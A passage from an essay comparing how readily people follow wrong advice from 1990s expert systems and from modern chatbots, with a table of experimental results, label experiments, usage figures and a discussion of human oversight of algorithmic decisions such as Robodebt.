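The same thing can happen in an office. Suppose an official has to approve 400 machine-drafted benefit decisions in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each. If 5% are wrong and she catches a third of those, she will sign 13 or 14 wrong decisions every day. When one causes a scandal, her signature will be on it, even though her managers set the workload.

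Making the organisation responsible for whether the review works is a better answer than removing the human, which would not solve this, as Robodebt shows. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He proposes requiring agencies to show that their oversight works before they use an algorithm. An agency could test this by adding known errors to its reviewers' work and counting how many they find. If they find few, the agency would have to give reviewers more time or better evidence, or stop relying on them as a safeguard.

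The individual can still deserve blame. LoDuca could have looked up the cases in his brief, and he had the authority to refuse to sign it. The official with 72 seconds had no time to find the errors and no say in the workload. Investigators can also examine the conduct of more senior people. After the royal commission on Robodebt, Australia's public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct, including two former department heads.

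A council that uses chatbot-drafted reports could run a similar test by misreporting a trial in one report and deleting the strongest objection to the recommendation from another. If the officer signs both without comment, the council has learned that her approval is a very weak check on the reports.

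## Expert systems and chatbots compared

People who see a chatbot's answer seem to follow it about as readily as earlier users followed expert systems. The bigger change is how often people see such answers. Both conclusions are tentative because most of the available figures measure different things, and the experiments on expert systems and on chatbots used different people and questions.

### The figures side by side

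People agreed with an expert system's wrong advice on law cases 79% of the time, and people who consulted a chatbot about puzzles followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable, so they do not show whether deference has changed since the 1990s. The people judging law cases received the advice whether or not they wanted it, along with a correct analysis from an attorney. The puzzle solvers chose to consult the chatbot, and many would have given the same wrong answer without it. The table shows how the main results differ in these respects.

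| Adviser and study | Task | Users | Advice wrong? | First answer given? | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system (Dijkstra) | Law cases | 71 participants | Yes | Unclear | Agreement with the advice | 79% |
| Computer reading (Hillson) | Electrocardiograms | 40 doctors | Yes, in three cases | No | Making the suggested error | 87%, or 70% without the reading |
| Diagnostic programs (Friedman) | Difficult diagnoses | 216 students and doctors | Sometimes | Yes | Right first diagnoses abandoned | 15% |
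| Risk score (VioGén) | Danger of domestic abuse | Spanish police | Unknown | No | Ratings left unchanged | About 95% |
| AI rating (Dratsch and colleagues) | Mammograms | 27 radiologists | Yes | No | Wrong ratings given | 55% to 80%, depending on experience |
| AI verdict (Mishra and colleagues) | Used-car prices | 240 people | Yes, for a quarter of cars | No | Wrong verdicts accepted | 61% |
| Algorithm's estimate (Logg and colleagues) | Guessing a person's weight | 202 people | Not by design | Yes | Weight of advice | 0.45 |
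| Chatbot (Shaw and Nave) | Puzzles | 359 people | Yes, for some puzzles | No | Wrong answers followed after consulting | 80% |
| Chatbot (Jones and colleagues) | Physics, logic and general facts | 420 students | Yes | Yes | Confident right answers abandoned, without feedback | 38% or 48% |
| Supposed chatbot (Amiot and colleagues) | Wilderness survival | 48 people | Sometimes | Yes | Answers changed when contradicted | 64% |
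| Supposed personal AI (Liu and Sinchaisri) | Municipal forecasts | 69 students | Varied | Yes | Weight of advice | 0.55 or 0.41, depending on the method |
| AI summary (Xu and colleagues) | Disputed health topics | 2,004 adults | No agreed answer | No | Difference in attitude from people without a summary | About 0.25 standard deviations |

A single experiment can produce several figures. In the used-car experiment, people followed 69.5% of the AI's verdicts overall and 61% of its wrong ones. When they overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one, according to Mishra and colleagues.

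*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a method that can put some of these results on the same scale. It counts only people who would otherwise have disagreed with the advice. Where nobody gave a first answer, a comparison group shows how many those would have been:

acceptance rate = (disagreement without the advice − disagreement with it) / disagreement without the advice

In Hillson's trial, doctors who did not see the misleading electrocardiogram readings avoided the suggested error in 30% of their diagnoses, compared with 13% for doctors who saw them. The readings lowered that rate by 17 of its 30 points, which gives an acceptance rate of 57%. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Consulting it when it was wrong lowered accuracy by about 27 points, so by roughly the same method, people gave up 59% of the answers they would have got right.

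The close match is partly luck. Hillson's result comes from about 20 doctors in each group and only three cases, so the true rate could be far lower or higher. The chatbot figure depends on the assumption that people who opened the chatbot would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, which may be wrong if they opened it mainly for puzzles they found hard. This is still probably the closest available comparison between a program from the era of expert systems and a chatbot, and it shows no sign of a large change.

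The two weights of advice in the table are also roughly comparable. Liu and Sinchaisri tested three supposed advisers separately. They estimated weights of 0.65 for a city's own AI system (plausible range 0.42 to 0.79), 0.55 for a personal AI (0.36 to 0.70) and 0.55 for a human expert (0.37 to 0.71). These ranges largely overlap. When they instead averaged each participant's weights, the human expert came first at 0.44, followed by the personal AI at 0.41 and the city's AI at 0.38. The first method gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the participant's forecast.

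The participants also saw the advisers in the same order and on different tasks, so the order or the tasks could have caused even a clear gap. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that people weigh AI and human advice differently, and it is too imprecise to show that they weigh them equally.

Other pairs of rows are not directly comparable. Participants in Friedman's trial abandoned 15% of their right diagnoses, compared with 38% or 48% in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, but the diagnostic programs often suggested the right diagnosis, while the chatbot always argued against the student's right answer. The police figure can't be compared with the experimental ones because an unknown share of the agreement is coincidence. The figure for AI summaries measures a change in opinion, not how many people followed a summary.

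### Pooled studies and trends

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) provides a baseline for the weights of advice. It combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people, all from before ChatGPT. The average weight was 0.39. It was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. The weights for algorithms and AI in the table are mostly within or close to this range, so they don't need a special explanation.

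Bailey and colleagues also found that, when the description was neutral, people gave more weight to advice on subjective or uncertain matters than on matters with one right answer. This is a reason to doubt that people stick more to their own judgment when no answer can be proved right. But the uncertain matters included share prices and ratings of doctors, about which few people have convictions.

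Two other analyses pooled experiments on whether people prefer humans or AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) covers 76,142 people and finds a modest average aversion to AI (0.21 standard deviations). *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers 82,078 people and finds that the preference depends on the task. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when it seemed more capable than humans and the task didn't seem to need a personal approach. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50. According to MIT Sloan, a group of coders rated each task on both points, so the result depends partly on their judgment. The coders might reasonably have disagreed about advice on a fluoride vote, because it depends on both trial results and the voter's values.

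*Not all AI is created equal* found that people's responses to AI became less negative over two decades of experiments, especially when they were judging its competence, and that aversion was close to zero in the most recent years. An article of the same title from Esade, the business school of one of the researchers, describes the decline in aversion as strongest since 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

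This trend doesn't show that people now follow machines more than they followed expert systems. The data begin around 2005, after the main period of expert systems, and mostly concern people's opinions of AI. Some of the change may also reflect which products researchers chose to test. One of the two analyses found that robots provoked the most negative responses, while the other found that people's preference for AI was stronger for robots than for algorithms without a body.

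### The same advice under different labels

If the word "chatbot" carried special authority, people would follow the same advice more when they believed a chatbot wrote it. Researchers can test this by changing only the label.

People usually rate advice more highly when it is labelled as human. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that people rated medical advice 0.28 standard deviations more reliable when they thought a human, rather than an AI, had written it. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that people rated advice in an AI's style more highly with an expert label than with no label. In *ChatGPT, is the influenza vaccination useful?*, Beckmann, Link and Bachl tested arguments for vaccination on 1,029 people. According to SciComm Bites, arguments labelled as coming from medical experts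 got the highest ratings and those labelled as ChatGPT's got the lowest.

Calling an AI a specialist does not seem to make people trust it more. In July 2025, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg showed 1,502 Americans health advice attributed to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT (*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, 2026). People found the human nurse's advice the most credible, and PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* reports that they trusted the AI nurse no more than ChatGPT. This is some evidence against the idea that an expert system's narrow expertise would make people trust it more than a general chatbot.

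Whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much as its source, and sometimes more. One scenario, about freezing eggs to delay having children, involved personal values. A conservative or liberal slant changed how biased people thought the advice was, but this effect did not reliably depend on whether the adviser was human.

People don't always rate humans more favourably than machines. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found that doctors rated correct advice more highly when it carried an AI label. In the 1998 experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues, people thought an expert system was more objective than a human who gave the same argument. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge flawed arguments, found that labels influenced even people who used AI a lot.

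Labels have less effect on what people do. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked 273 people to estimate teams' chances of winning matches at the 2024 Olympics. Participants saw a figure that was slightly too high or too low, labelled as coming from an AI or an expert. Replacing the low figure with the high one, which was about 15 percentage points higher, raised estimates by 5.4 points under the AI label and 4.1 points under the expert label. The difference between the labels could be due to chance.

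Afterwards, 29% of participants said the expert's figures were the most helpful, and 17% said the AI's were. The other 51% said neither had helped, but their estimates still moved by 2.7 points. So participants tended to say they preferred the expert but did not follow him more than the AI, and many did not notice that they had followed either.

Two other experiments fit this pattern. In *Do as AI say*, radiologists rated advice on chest X-rays as worse when it was labelled as coming from AI, but wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) reports that people initially adopted 56% of the investment advice labelled as human and 57.7% of the advice labelled as an algorithm's. The algorithm's lead grew to 16 percentage points by the seventh day, but almost disappeared after it made an error.

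In an article in Stuff, researchers report that people were as willing to follow ChatGPT's legal advice as a lawyer's, even when they knew which was which. But ChatGPT and the lawyers had written different advice, so the advice differed in content as well as in label.

These experiments suggest that labelling advice as a chatbot's gives it little extra influence over what people do, but they can't show whether the chatbot's prose or the conversation adds any. In an experiment by Li and Aral, people trusted text somewhat less when it was labelled as coming from AI rather than a search engine, but the experiment measured trust and willingness to share, not whether people followed what they read. A more useful experiment for this comparison would give everyone the same wrong advice, telling some people it came from an expert system and others that it came from a chatbot.

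### Who asks, and what happens when the answer is wrong

The typical user of an expert system was a professional working on a case in her own field. Her training helped her enter the right facts and recognise some bad advice, although doctors still abandoned correct diagnoses because of it. A chatbot's user needs no training, and she may ask because she knows little about the subject.

Chatbots also cover far more subjects than expert systems did. Someone who finds a chatbot reliable for recipes and train times may trust it on fluoride, even though its accuracy on recipes is little evidence of its accuracy on fluoride. A doctor could not make this mistake with MYCIN, which gave advice only on infections.

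OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and the number has probably grown since. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, estimates that users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by July 2025. About half of the messages they classified sought information or advice, while about 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, such as a draft or some code. By topic, 29% concerned practical guidance and 24% sought information. Google said in July 2025 that more than 2 billion people a month were using its AI Overviews.

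These figures don't show how many questions were contested, but if even one ChatGPT message in a thousand was, people were asking it 2.5 million contested questions a day. OpenAI says that "hundreds of millions of people" ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week (quoted by Landrum and colleagues).

A doctor could trace MYCIN's advice to its rules, whereas a chatbot's stated reasons may not describe how it produced its answer. An expert system also gives the same advice whenever it receives the same facts, so a colleague can reproduce an error and the developers can correct the rule. A chatbot's answer may change with the wording of the question, the user's opinions or the version of the model, so two neighbours who ask about fluoride might get different advice without knowing it. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, ChatGPT advised people to give much less than it gave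 when it made the decision itself.

A doctor who followed MYCIN would have remained responsible for the prescription, so she had a professional reason to check it. Someone who asks a chatbot about her own affairs usually suffers the consequences of a mistake herself, although companies can sometimes be liable too. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. With advice on how to vote, it is much harder to say who could be liable, because nobody could prove that the advice was wrong.

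A laboratory result or a colleague could expose a bad prescription from an expert system. Chatbot conversations are mostly private, so other people rarely see the errors. These differences give chatbot users fewer chances to discover a mistake, but they don't show that the users are more inclined to defer.

### An old tendency or a stronger one

One reading of this evidence is that people have long tended to follow machines and now have more opportunities to do so. If so, they should follow chatbots and older programs at similar rates when the questions and the quality of the advice are similar. Easier access to advice should increase its total influence even if each answer is no more influential than before.

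The acceptance rates for the electrocardiograms and the puzzles fit the first prediction, as do the label experiments. Liu and Sinchaisri's evidence on access bears on the second. In some rounds, participants had to type a short code before they could see the personal AI's forecast. They obtained the forecast in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and 25% when it had ten. Of the 69 participants, 20 never obtained it in these rounds.

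When the forecast appeared automatically beside the city AI's, participants gave it a weight of 0.28. If they gave it the same weight after typing a ten-character code, its average influence would be about 0.07 across all those rounds, including the ones in which they didn't type the code. Showing it automatically would then quadruple its influence without making anyone more deferential. The codes grew longer during the experiment, so tiredness may explain some of the fall in use. But typing ten characters is much less trouble than consulting an early diagnostic program.

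The other reading is that general, fluent and always available answers produce stronger deference. If so, people would accept a wrong answer more often when it comes in a chatbot's prose than when it comes as a bare verdict. They would also carry trust from one subject to another, and constant access would make them less likely to form their own view.

The best support for this concerns fluency. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a conversation changed far more students' minds than a bare message did, although the conversation also gave them reasons. But the form of an answer already mattered in the experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues, where problems seemed easier when the answers were written as if-then rules and labelled as coming from an expert system.

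The evidence on constant availability is mixed. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) found that people responded less to an algorithm's advice when it came more often, the opposite of what this reading predicts. But in the film-question experiments, a chatbot almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. This suggests that people stop at the machine's answer when one is available, although an expert system that could answer the same questions might have had the same effect.

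Whether trust in a machine's answers on one topic carries over to other topics is mostly untested. In Landes and colleagues' study of moral dilemmas, a chatbot's nonsense answers to other problems did not reliably reduce its influence. This suggests that bad experiences don't always carry over, but it doesn't show whether good ones do.

The first reading fits more of the evidence, but it has an advantage because it predicts similar results, and small experiments often miss real differences. The second could still be right about long conversations, which expert systems could not offer in the same form and which label experiments don't test. A fairer test would give people voting on fluoride the same recommendation and reasons, either as a printed list of rules or in a conversation with a chatbot. If the conversation changed their views more than the list did, and the strength of the reasons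 mattered less in the conversation, that would be good evidence of a stronger kind of deference.
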